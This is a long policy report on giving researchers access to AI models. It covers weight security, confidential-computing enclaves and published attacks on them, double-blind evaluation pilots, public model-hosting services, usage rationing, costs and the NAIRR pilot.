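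Vetting does less to protect facts about a model's design. One researcher can cheaply discover the length of an internal vector, and the company can't take that information back once it is public. Vetting works here only if researchers keep their promises. Carlini and colleagues show that they can. They asked for permission, withheld the numbers that OpenAI wanted kept secret, and published after companies had put defenses in place. A company could restore full scores and logit bias for trusted users who accept similar terms and lose very little.

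Vetting is a poor defense against timing leaks because the people with the most reason to look for a researcher's prompts may be competitors in the same field, who would pass the same checks. Separate caches protect researchers from such competitors without requiring anyone to judge who is trustworthy.

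## Protecting a company's model on a computer it does not own

Users of a hosted model may learn a few facts about its design from its answers, but someone who controls the computer it runs on could copy all its weights. The company can close an account or change an API that reveals too much, but it can't recall copied weights or control what people do with them.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. In a study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta's model leaked after the company gave it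 to approved researchers, and an employee of an early customer leaked Mistral's.

A company that considers lending its model's weights to a public platform has to worry about the platform's staff and careless researchers as well as outside thieves.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists 38 kinds of attack and five security levels in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker a system should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk on data centers published by FAR.AI, a Level 1 system can stop amateurs at best. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is meant for a developer that is a priority target of a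 nation state.

RAND based the levels on expert judgment. It estimated how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker by taking a rough average of the experts' opinions, and the experts sometimes disagreed strongly. The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but they don't measure the probability of theft.

RAND wrote its scale for AI companies, so rating an ordinary university cluster takes some guesswork, but Level 1 or 2 seems likely. Competent staff and up-to-date software may keep out amateurs and many opportunistic criminals. But Level 3 also requires protection against insiders. Hundreds of students and visitors may have accounts on a university cluster, and several administrators can usually read any file. A separate machine with few administrators and no ordinary user accounts could probably be protected better than the rest of the cluster.

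RAND thought a model's weights were easier to protect than its design, because the weights are a huge file that most users never need to read directly, while the design is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), adapted the five levels to this kind of know-how, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation or read off a screen. A company that installs its model on somebody else's computer may have to show the platform's engineers some of its software so that they can fix faults. Some of its secrets would then be exposed even if the weights were perfectly protected.

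### How confidential computing works

Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit fairly easily. The difficulty is that a computer has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and administrators can normally read a computer's memory. Confidential computing sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, whose memory the administrators can't read. In the version that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe, the process goes roughly as follows:

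1. The processor starts the enclave and creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in the computer's main memory. The key stays inside the hardware, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.
2. Each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. The fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, changes if anybody has altered the software.
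3. The processor signs the fingerprints with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed report is the attestation.
4. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. The report must also include a random number that the company has just chosen, so the host can't send an old report.
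5. If everything matches, the company releases the key that decrypts the weights, or sends the weights themselves, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave loads the weights and runs the model.

Large models also need protected GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs sign their own report, and their protected mode covers up to eight GPUs and the connections between them.

A fingerprint is useful only if the company knows which program produced it. If the program's source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can rebuild the program and check the fingerprint. A match shows that the enclave is running the agreed software, but not that the software is safe. If the software allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change it after the company had checked the report. Enclaves therefore need modified software, with no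 remote login, screen or keyboard access and tight limits on what it can send out.

This process also restores some of the company's power to withdraw a model. The host needs the company's key again each time the enclave restarts, and the company can refuse to provide it. The two sides could also agree on software that shuts itself down after a set date.

### Who the company still has to trust

The company has to trust the chip manufacturers. Intel and AMD don't publish the source code of their processors' lowest layers of software, so outsiders can't rebuild and check it. If a manufacturer's signing keys leaked, an attacker could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. Trask and colleagues consider the guarantee strong as long as the host and the manufacturer don't collude.

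The company also has to trust the software inside the enclave, since a flaw in any layer could expose the weights. If it uses a third-party service to check the attestation, it has to trust that service too.

Confidential computing doesn't stop users from extracting facts about the model through its API or training another model on its answers. It can also make these users harder to catch, because the company may no longer see the queries. The enclave could include a filter and a limit on each user's requests, but the company would have to set the rules in advance and couldn't investigate unusual traffic as it appeared.

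### Slowdowns

In early tests, protection slowed the models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most queries and almost none for larger models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that throughput on H100s fell by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs.

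Two studies from 2026 show that protection can slow a model down much more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two open-weight models on one H100 for Mozilla. With protection on, total output fell by 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%. The larger model reached its maximum output at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

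Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced output by between almost nothing and 48% on a newer server with eight B200s, depending mainly on the software. After they tuned the software, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its output on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With unmodified software, a model with 8 billion weights lost 34–39%.

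In tests, the GPUs calculated as fast with protection as without it, but each command from the processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted channel. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds 2.2 milliseconds. In a test of that program, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it. The delay matters less when many users share a step, and software can avoid most of it by recording the commands once and replaying them together. Separately, encrypting the traffic between GPUs made training 10–13% slower.

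Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they also published the high ones. Their explanation might account for Mozilla's results. Wang and colleagues didn't measure what took up the time.

This technology may be poorly suited to interpretability research, because researchers who interrupt a model to read or change its activations can't always replay a recorded sequence of commands. When Asad and Grunseid switched the recording off, protection cut a 9-billion-weight model's output by 48%, from 246 to 127 tokens per second. A public host could tolerate a 3% loss, but with a 48% loss it would need almost twice as many GPUs to produce the same output. Neither of the 2026 studies tested an interpretability experiment, so the slowdown in practice is unknown.

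Model size is another limit. Eight B200s have 1,464 GB of usable memory, so the heavily compressed version of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit with only 64 GB left for users' conversations. The full version would need 31 B200s across four servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected models running on several servers, and Trask and colleagues list such clusters as future work. A company's most advanced model could well be too big for the systems tested so far.

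### Attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the latest protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the attacker installs a device between the processor and its memory and uses the data it captures to extract secret keys. The device costs less than $1,000. The attacker must also control the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An outside thief would struggle to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but the machine's host already has them.

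A host with a stolen signing key could also send the company a convincing attestation report for an enclave that didn't exist, and the company would release its weights to an unprotected machine. NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the processor's enclave, so the researchers could defeat its attestation too.

Both manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of physical attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left its earlier position unchanged. In response to two similar attacks on older memory, Intel (2025) had recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors, which gives additional protection against one of those attacks. It had also advised customers to consider a machine's physical security, and noted that hosts can use certificates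 to prove which machines they control. A company could therefore accept reports only from particular machines in a room it had inspected. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere would then be useless, although people with access to that room would remain a risk.

AMD has sometimes fixed flaws that its stated policy excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access and that AMD considered out of scope.

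Some later attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could use software alone to read and change an AMD enclave's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack had a 100% success rate. Other researchers claimed that a host could infer sensitive data from Intel's enclaves by observing timing and the processor's cache. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers could prevent this by following its guidance when writing the software that runs inside the enclave.

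The Hacker News (2026) described two more AMD flaws, Skyfall and Mior, which attackers can exploit only if they control the software that manages a server's virtual machines. AMD's fixes for the processors are dated August 12, but it did not plan to give server makers the firmware they needed until November and December. In September 2026, the same site reported another attack, DDRop, on both AMD's and Intel's enclaves.

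Security fixes protect a company's model only if the host installs them. The attestation includes the versions of the lowest-level software, so the company can refuse to send weights to an outdated machine. But if a fix takes months to reach the server, the company must either accept a known flaw or suspend everyone's research.

Confidential computing probably protects well against outside intruders and nosy administrators. It also forces a dishonest host to mount a deliberate, skilled attack, whereas on an ordinary machine an administrator could just copy the model file. That would help a university cluster resist insiders, but a company that fears a government's intelligence service shouldn't rely on it alone.

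### Sending approved code to the model

A platform can also protect the weights from researchers by letting them send code to the model and receive only agreed results. The nonprofit OpenMined has developed PySyft, software for this kind of work, since 2017. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a process in which a researcher first gets a mock model and mock data, which behave like the real ones but contain nothing secret. The researcher uses them to write and test an experiment, then submits the code with rules about what goes in, what comes out and when it may run. Each party reviews the code and checks the enclave's attestation. After both approve, the enclave runs the code on the real model and data, sends the result to the people entitled to it and shuts down.

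Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company's model represents users' political views. The researcher's code could run 1,000 prompts, train a classifier on the activations and return only its accuracy. The company wouldn't see the prompts, and the researcher wouldn't see the weights or activations. If each run returned one eight-byte number, copying a model as large as Llama 3 405B would take about 100 billion runs, so nobody could realistically do it that way.

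The protection depends on how well the company reviews the code. A dishonest researcher could hide secret information in an innocent-looking result, and a careless one could print activations in an error message. Strict limits on the format and size of results would block many such leaks.

Either party may also want to hide part of its code. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose a tool that checks whether the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can then accept the code without reading every line.

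Approving each computation takes time. In OpenMined's first pilot with an AI company, approving and running one computation took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the code and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. At that rate, a researcher running 20 experiments a day would spend more than nine hours in meetings. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

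A company could speed this up by approving a class of experiments in advance. NNsight's original intervention graphs would suit advance approval better than its current design, because a computer can check them more easily than researchers' own code. The team behind OpenMined's first pilot suggested using NNsight to let researchers propose experiments without seeing a model's full design.

### OpenMined's pilots

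OpenMined has tested this approach with several companies and public bodies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions work with Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. OpenMined also collaborates with NIST, the US standards agency, on secure evaluations, and was a launch partner of the NAIRR pilot.

The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute tested whether two organizations could agree on a computation and run it without showing each other their assets. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests.

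In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a real proprietary model. Google DeepMind wanted outsiders to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without receiving its weights, and the outsiders wanted to keep their questions secret from Google. If a company sees a test, the questions may end up in its next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and inflate that model's score. The evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

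| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts on hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm; a separate private set on harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Machine | An H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | An H100 enclave on Google's cloud |
| What the evaluators could see | The mock data, the code and GPT-2's design | Their own prompts and the model's replies, but not the weights |
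| What the developer could see | The mock data and the code | Neither the prompts nor the replies |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the 2026 pilots as the first in which two organizations used enclaves to protect assets that were actually confidential. This is an advance on using GPT-2 and five rows of data. But the pilots involved only one GPU and one of Google's smaller models, and the technical report doesn't give the number of prompts or the model's scores. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% overhead but don't report their own measurement.

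The pilots also left some gaps in the protection. Gemini's private software was too much work to replace entirely with functions the evaluators could inspect, so AVERI agreed to proceed without a full check. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires.

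For a public platform, the most important limitation is that none of the pilots put secret weights on a computer that the model's developer didn't control. In the 2026 pilots, Google ran its own model on its own cloud, so they mainly tested whether an evaluator could hide its questions from Google. The 2024 pilot used another company's cloud, but the model was public.

### Other ways to protect the weights

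A company could instead keep its weights on its own servers, or install them on a network with no connection to the internet, as OpenAI has done on a classified network at Los Alamos. The table compares these options with enclaves and approved code. It assumes the operator is competent, and a particular contract could change some entries.

| Design | Protection of the weights | Research depth | Main cost | Privacy of researchers' queries |
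|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own servers | The weights stay put; users may still extract facts or distill the model | Whatever the company offers, often only prompts and replies | Usage fees, or the company's staff time | The company can see the queries |
| Enclave on a public machine | Good against intruders; weaker against a determined host | Activations are possible in principle; the 2026 pilots used prompts and replies | Suitable hardware, slower output and software reviews | Can be private from both the company and the host |
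| Approved code | Good against careless researchers; needs an enclave to guard against the host | Deep for planned experiments, poor for open-ended exploration | Time to review each experiment or class of experiments | Reviewers see the code; an enclave can hide the data |
| Isolated network | Good against remote thieves; depends on staff and physical security | Could include all the model's internals | A dedicated machine, guards and travel | The operator can see the queries; the company needn't |

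RAND notes that commercial models usually have to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate. A research copy could stay offline, and researchers could use it in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, staff screening and on-site document rooms among the safeguards that other industries use. An offline copy in a supervised room would allow very deep access, but a machine that only a few visitors can use is idle much of the time. This arrangement suits a short audit better than a doctoral project.

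For most academic research, the best choice may be to send approved code to the company's own servers. Researchers could then analyze activations without the company having to move its weights or trust another organization's hardware. The company would see the researchers' prompts, but many researchers could accept this if the prompts weren't confidential and the company promised not to train on them.

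Enclaves are more useful when the queries are sensitive, such as secret test questions or patients' records. Even then, the 2026 pilots suggest that the company can often keep the enclave in its own cloud. Moving the weights to a public machine makes the most sense when the data can't leave the institution that holds it, and such institutions often already have guarded buildings and isolated networks.

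## How public model-hosting services have worked in practice

Computing centers in the US and Europe now run many services that host open-weight models, which need no protection from theft. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, an account of the main supercomputing conference, found that more centers had started serving models than expected, often without a clear direction. (Lockwood works for VAST Data, a data storage company.)

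Four services have published useful figures. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened its service in July 2024. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheduling software behind it and the first ten months of use. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) and *ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026) show how it had grown by the summer of 2026. *National LLM Service Hosted at CERIT-SC Crosses 100 Billion Processed Tokens Milestone* (e-INFRA CZ) covers the Czech national service. The computing center at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen, Germany, has written a frank account of its service's first six months (NHR@FAU, 2026). Jetstream2, a research cloud at Indiana University, describes its smaller service in *Inference Service Overview*.

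| Service | Models | Machines | Use | Speed and waits | Login and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | About 35, with about ten loaded (June 2026) | Ten servers with eight A100 GPUs each, plus newer machines (August 2026) | 76 users, 8.7 million requests and over 10 billion tokens in ten months from July 2024 | 10–15 minutes to load an inactive model | Laboratory account; no price listed |
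| e-INFRA CZ | Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5.1 and smaller ones (April 2026) | Two large Nvidia servers with 3.5 TB of GPU memory, plus mid-range GPUs | Over 1,700 users and 100 billion tokens by April 2026 | Over 2,000 tokens per second at peak for Qwen 3.5 | National research account; no price listed |
| NHR@FAU | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and others (June 2026) | Six donated Hopper GPUs and a small one, plus temporary loans | Over 200 API keys; up to 1 million requests and 2 billion tokens a day | Up to 45 minutes for some requests | Personal API key; free |
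| Jetstream2 | Four (October 2026) | Six H100 GPUs | Live figures on how busy each model is | Up to 180 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b | Account with ACCESS, an NSF program; free |

The token totals aren't directly comparable. Argonne counts only the tokens its models generated, while the Czech total also includes the tokens users sent. Coding agents resend the whole conversation, their list of tools and any open files at every turn, so the input to the Czech models that agents use was 17 or 18 times as long as the output. If that ratio held for all 100 billion tokens, the Czech models generated 5 to 6 billion, roughly half of Argonne's total.

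A few people also account for much of the use. At Argonne, 49 batch jobs, in which a user submits thousands of prompts as one file, produced 6.2 billion of the 10 billion tokens. One person in Erlangen used almost 5 billion tokens in four weeks, more than 15% of the service's total.

### Queues and quick answers

Supercomputers normally run jobs from a queue. A researcher submits a job, such as a twelve-hour climate simulation, and a scheduling program starts it when enough processors are free. The machine stays busy because there is always more work waiting, and researchers accept that their jobs may not start for hours. But people who send a question to a model expect an answer in seconds. If each question were a separate job, it would have to wait in the queue and then load hundreds of gigabytes of weights before the model could start answering.

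A center's funding may forbid it from setting machines aside to serve models. NHR@FAU has many GPUs, but it bought almost all of them with grants that don't allow it to dedicate them permanently to this use, and its ordinary jobs already fill them. The service therefore relied on six GPUs that research groups in Hof and Würzburg had paid for, and on others that the center's director lent temporarily.

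Another solution is to make the service work with the queue. *Chat AI* (2024) describes a service in Göttingen built around Slurm, a common scheduling program. The service's developers have published its code. Argonne's FIRST can work with Slurm and other schedulers.

### A request at Argonne

A chemist who wants to ask Llama 3.1 405B about a reaction on the service run by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) first logs in through Globus, which lets researchers use their home institution's account on other institutions' systems. Globus issues a digital pass, which the chemist's program attaches to every request. According to ALCF's user guide, the pass lasts 48 hours and renews automatically, but users have to log in again every 30 days.

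The request goes to a gateway, a separate computer that checks the pass and the request's format and applies any limits. In the original design, the gateway sends the request to the supercomputer through Globus Compute, a service on Amazon's cloud, and the reply returns the same way. Tanikanti and colleagues present FIRST as a private alternative to commercial clouds, so researchers with confidential data should know that their requests and replies may pass through one. In August 2026, requests to Sophia, the machine with the A100s, still went through Globus Compute, while Metis and Minerva, two newer additions to the service, received theirs directly.

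The chemist chooses a machine by using its web address. FIRST's developers also tested automatic routing between two machines. The software chose a machine where the requested model was already running or in the queue. If there was none, it chose one with free servers, and otherwise it used the first machine on its list.

If the model is already loaded, it starts answering immediately. If not, FIRST submits a job to the queue, waits for free servers and loads the weights. Llama 3.1 405B takes up three Sophia servers, each with 320 GB of GPU memory. The chemist can check beforehand whether the model is live, loading, queued or offline.

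The extra steps slow down a lightly used service. Tanikanti and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on one Sophia server with one request arriving every second. The median reply took 9.2 seconds through FIRST and 3.0 seconds when requests went directly to the model's server. When 1,000 requests arrived at once, FIRST was faster, at 46.9 seconds compared with 80.2, because the gateway handled simultaneous requests better than the server did. Both waits are long for a conversation but would hardly matter to someone processing a large batch of documents overnight.

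Centers that run models on their own machines differ in who can see users' prompts. NHR@FAU doesn't log the content of requests. Jetstream2 keeps prompts on the university's machines, but its administrators can read them to check that users follow the rules. The National Research Platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs* explains that users of this NSF-funded network of shared machines can keep their cached prompts separate from other people's by adding a setting to their requests. Users who don't know about the timing leaks that Gu and colleagues found may not think to add it.

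### Loading and dropping models

The ALCF reserved ten Sophia servers for the service. Five keep popular models loaded all the time, and the other five load the rest of the catalog as users request it. A model loaded on request can stay loaded for up to 24 hours, but the service unloads it if nobody uses it for two hours.

The two-hour rule gives the chemist quick answers to follow-up questions. But if the chemist asks only one question, 24 GPUs on three of the five rotating servers sit idle for two hours unless somebody else uses the same model.

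FIRST can also start extra copies of a busy model. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B, going from one copy to four raised total output from 1,432 to 4,131 tokens per second and cut the median wait from 54.5 to 16.0 seconds. Four copies produced only 2.9 times the output of one because Globus Compute couldn't distribute requests quickly enough. Each copy also filled a server that could have held another model. Argonne may soon have more capacity, as Salim lists a new machine, Tara, with 672 servers of four GPUs each, but describes request routing only for the other three machines.

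Jetstream2 avoids loading delays by offering only four models and keeping all of them loaded. It often has to remove a model to add a new one. It offered DeepSeek R1 for 15 months, but offered Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can interpret images, for less than eight weeks.

Public hosts drop models, as companies do, although the ALCF claims in an annual report that its service is more stable than companies' models. Researchers who have no other machine big enough to run a dropped model can't use it, even if they can download the weights. In June 2026, NHR@FAU removed several large models, including Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3, because it could not find more sponsors for hardware. Its announcement quotes a researcher who still had many publications to screen with MiniMax M3 for a literature review and was "heavily dependent on continued access".

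### Ways to ration a free service

NHR@FAU started limiting access on June 22, 2026, after some requests had taken up to 45 minutes. It had considered charging users but thought this would do more harm than good, because someone in charge of a budget would have to approve every new API key, students would lose access, and the center would need more staff to send out bills.

The simplest limit caps how many requests a user can run at once. In May 2026, the National Research Platform's *Fair Use Policy* allowed each user two on Kimi, four on GLM-4.7 and 16 on gpt-oss. The limits were twice as high for users from the San Diego Supercomputer Center and Internet2, which had contributed GPUs. The platform did not yet enforce the limits automatically and asked users to report slow service.

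This method prevents one person from filling a machine with thousands of requests, but it treats all requests equally regardless of length. On the Czech service, the median prompt to Kimi K2.6 was about 2,200 tokens, but one in 20 prompts was around 100,000 tokens or longer. Two users with the same limit can therefore put very different loads on the machine.

Counting tokens is fairer. The NCSA, the supercomputing center in Illinois that hosts NDIF's machine, runs a service called Lumen that gives users a budget of "coins" to spend on any model. Each model has one rate for input and another for output:

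cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

At rates of 0.5 coins per million tokens for questions and 1.0 for answers, a 1,000-token question with a 300-token answer costs 0.0005 + 0.0003 = 0.0008 coins. According to NCSA's *Profile & API Keys*, the budget refills every hour up to a maximum, and the service blocks requests when the budget runs out. Steady users should hardly notice the limit, but someone with a deadline may need an exception.

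Public compute platforms more often grant GPU-hours. Argonne's speed test makes it possible to convert these into tokens. One Sophia server with eight GPUs produced 1,677 tokens per second with Llama 3.3 70B, so:

1,677 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ 8 GPUs = 754,650 tokens per GPU-hour

At that rate, one GPU would take 16 minutes to generate the 200,000 tokens of replies in GovAI's example of a bias study, and the whole server would take two minutes. The UK's largest grant for first-time users, 10,000 GPU-hours, would produce about 7.5 billion tokens if the GPUs were equally fast.

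These are best cases, because the test kept the server busy with 1,000 short conversations. Real services are often much less busy. At the tested speed, a single server could have generated the 10 billion tokens that Argonne's users generated in ten months in 69 days. Yao, who built a similar service for Swiss universities, reports 14 billion tokens in a year on a system that grew to about 100 A100s. At the tested speed, 100 A100s could generate 14 billion tokens in about eight days. The comparison is rough, since the services ran many models and the GPUs may have had other work. But it suggests that a host with a varied catalog spends much of its machine time keeping models ready, which a limit on tokens doesn't account for.

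Agents can quickly use up the spare capacity. Argonne's service averaged 33 million tokens a day early on, and Erlangen's handled 60 times that on its busiest days with far fewer GPUs, though its count may also include input tokens. Two users of the Erlangen service remarked that just a few people running coding agents can create a very large load. Salim also cites agents as a reason Argonne needs more capacity.

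### Costs compared with commercial APIs

e-INFRA CZ has published the most detailed cost comparison. Its two main servers cost about $1 million. Spread over three years, with 20% added for electricity, cooling and staff, this comes to about $33,300 a month, or roughly $20 for each person who has ever used the service. The same month's tokens would have cost about $25,800 from Chinese companies that host the same models, and about $137,900 at prices similar to those of Anthropic's Sonnet.

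The operators argue that the higher price is the right comparison, because the Czech cybersecurity agency restricts institutions' use of models hosted in China. By that comparison, the service saves more than $104,000 a month.

e-INFRA CZ's figure probably overstates the savings. Companies outside China, such as Fireworks and Groq, also sell access to open-weight models, usually for much less than Anthropic charges for its own. Commercial providers often give discounts for text they have recently processed, which would greatly reduce costs for agents that keep resending the same files, and e-INFRA CZ doesn't say whether its figure accounts for this. Because the service is free, researchers also probably use more tokens than they would buy at Sonnet's prices.

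The estimate of the service's own costs may be too low as well. Adding 20% provides only about $5,600 a month for electricity, cooling and staff. But the operators would have to spend about $110,000 a month on these before the service cost as much as buying the same tokens at Sonnet's prices.

The estimated cost of buying the Erlangen service's output commercially depends heavily on which prices are used. NHR@FAU gives OpenAI's prices for its best models as $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On OpenRouter, the average prices for gpt-oss-120b, one of the models the center hosts, were $0.10 and $0.40. The service handles two billion tokens on a busy day, which would cost between $10,000 and $30,000 at OpenAI's prices, depending on how many were output tokens, but only $200 to $800 at the gpt-oss-120b prices.

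Public hosting is therefore probably no cheaper than buying access to the same open-weight models from a company, and could easily cost more. It is much cheaper than using a leading company's best model for the same amount of text, though some researchers can now use even those models for free. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 researchers free access through 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*).

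### What the research gained

Token counts don't measure whether the research was any better. A billion tokens could come from a careful analysis of medical records or from an agent that repeatedly failed to fix the same bug.

Argonne reports that researchers in one project compared 15 models using more than 50,000 requests and finished 40% sooner than if they had installed the models themselves. The models generated only a little over a million tokens, which one Sophia server could produce in about ten minutes at the tested speed. The saving must therefore have come mainly from not having to set up the models. But Tanikanti and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the time the project would have taken if the researchers had installed the models themselves.

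Another of their examples is harder to believe. They report that a batch job generated just over a million tokens at 25,000 tokens per second and finished in "under 24 hours", compared with an estimated two days by hand, but a million tokens would take only 40 seconds at that speed.

Comments from heavy users of the Erlangen service give a better idea of what they would have done without it. One researcher used it to compare its models with commercial ones for a conference paper. Without the service, the researcher would have paid companies for the tokens, so the project would probably have happened anyway. Other users cared more about keeping their data on the university's machines than about the price, and had no commercial alternative they were willing to use. One group looks for details that identify patients in medical records, and another searches its own internal notes, which it would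 never send to a company.

The commenter who used almost 5 billion tokens in four weeks went back to commercial agents because they were "simply better". If many heavy users do the same, a service's busiest months may come from people trying it out.

NHR@FAU collected these comments while it was looking for permanent funding, so they probably overrepresent enthusiastic users. The center could get better evidence by asking everyone who had been using the models withdrawn in the June 2026 cuts whether they paid for a commercial service, made do with a smaller model or gave up their project.

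## Companies' models offered through science-funding programs

A computing center can host open-weight models itself, but researchers in a public program usually have to use a company's private models on the company's servers. The NAIRR pilot has provided this kind of access since 2024, using credits and accounts that companies donated.

### What companies pledged

The pilot started with contributions from 25 private partners. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* lists the main pledges. Besides its $1 million in credits, OpenAI offered up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve many minority students. Microsoft offered access to its models and $20 million in cloud credits, and NVIDIA offered $30 million in support, mostly computing.

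The pledges are hard to compare, since OpenAI's was a sum of money and Anthropic's was ten places for climate researchers. But OpenAI's $1.25 million was small next to the $50 million from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The pledges also covered only ordinary use of the models, and none mentioned access to a model's activations, gradients or weights.

Researchers couldn't apply for these contributions at first. The pilot chose its first 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, before a second call opened on May 6, 2024. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies whose resources became available in that call.

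Both model developers were still on the list in January 2026, when *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) showed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Two years into the pilot, its slide on companies' contributions still described these contributions as "So new we're still trying to decide how to classify them".

### From an application to an account

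Researchers can get open models straight from the pilot's website, but NSF requires an application for API access to some others. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explain how the process works:

1. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages, including a detailed estimate of the tokens or credits the project needs. The project must involve AI, and everyone on the team must work through an eligible organization in the US. Most resources don't require US citizenship.
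2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal, in rounds that take place about once a month. They consider whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the right experience and whether it needs what it is asking for.
3. A committee matches the successful proposals to resources. It includes a representative of every organization that provides them, and it can change the amount or substitute a different resource.
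4. The researcher hears the result within three months. Setting up access with the provider takes another one to three weeks.
5. The team has 12 months to use the award. It must report on its progress and share its results openly.

A researcher who only wants to try something out can request a start-up award, which covers one resource for up to three months. Reviewers decide within two weeks. Neither kind of award pays for the research itself, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have other funding for that.

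One of the two requests that Michael and Middelkoop present as excellent examples is for a proprietary model. The team behind a public data portal wanted $16,000 of credit for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so that the model could help the portal's visitors. It expected to use 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million, and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million:

(50 × $5) + (75 × $15) = $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year

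The team's own figure was $1,335 a month, which is a small error. The token estimate is harder to explain. The portal had about a million users a month, each making several queries, so 75 million output tokens would allow each user fewer than 60 words a month. Giving every user one 500-token answer a month would cost $7,500 for the output alone, or $90,000 a year. The team may have expected only a few visitors to use the model. If not, this project could have used 9% of OpenAI's $1 million.

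### How researchers used the models

NSF's published totals don't show how many projects used proprietary models. In September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects, while Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 research teams and educators. Both figures combine people who used a company's model with people who trained their own on a supercomputer.

The pilot's website lists each award and the resources it includes, so somebody could count the awards that included a company's model. That count wouldn't show how much of their credit researchers spent, or whether they could have done the same work with an open-weight model.

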